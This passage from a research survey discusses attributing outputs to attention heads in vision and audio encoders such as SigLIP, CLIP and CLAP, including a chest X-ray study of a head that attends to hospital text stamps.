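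SigLIP is a family of encoders trained on image-text pairs and used in many recent vision-language models. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) explains that SigLIP 2, unlike CLIP, has no class token. Instead, a learned query vector gathers information from the final patch tokens through an extra attention layer, called the pooling layer. A decomposition could split this layer by head and patch, as in the ResNets. To measure an earlier head's contribution, the decomposition would have to trace what that head added to every patch token and how the pooling layer transformed it. SigLIP has its own text encoder, so labeling would not require CompAlign. *Where To Look?* (2026), which traces how image encoders influence vision-language models, lists SigLIP as planned work.

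In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) used attention alone to search for heads in a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet. They found one that often attends to the corner of a chest X-ray, where hospitals stamp text. In 62% of 200 images, it gave the corner more than twice as much attention per patch as the center. When they painted over the stamp with realistic texture, attention to the lungs rose 1.52-fold in those images and didn't change in the others.

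They then ablated the head in a classifier fine-tuned for chest X-rays. Predictions changed for 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Ablating two more heads raised these shares to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the classifier stores the stamp's information redundantly in other heads. But their tests show only that the stamp attracts the head's attention, not that it affects the diagnosis. The classifier may not use what this head copies. Painting over the stamps and checking whether the predictions change would test this directly.

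A CLIP model fine-tuned on medical images might be easier to start with, because it keeps a text encoder. *From Weights to Concepts* reports that fine-tuning CLIP mostly changes the strength of directions that its heads already have. If that holds for medical images, labels from the original encoder would be a reasonable first guess for the fine-tuned one.

*CircuitProbe* (2025) also selects heads by attention. To find "temporal" heads in video language models, it keeps those that give substantial attention to the video and spread it over several frames that are far enough apart. These criteria don't measure what a head copies from the frames.

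CLAP is a close audio counterpart to CLIP that places sounds and texts in a shared space. *COMET* (2026) breaks CLAP's embeddings into concept directions, but like SpLiCE for CLIP, it works with the whole embedding and doesn't trace the directions to heads. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) describes CLAP's internal representations as insufficiently understood. CLAP already has the text directions for labeling heads, but its audio encoders vary. Some versions use a transformer with windowed attention, and RepDecompose would be useful for these. Others use a convolutional network, which has no attention heads.
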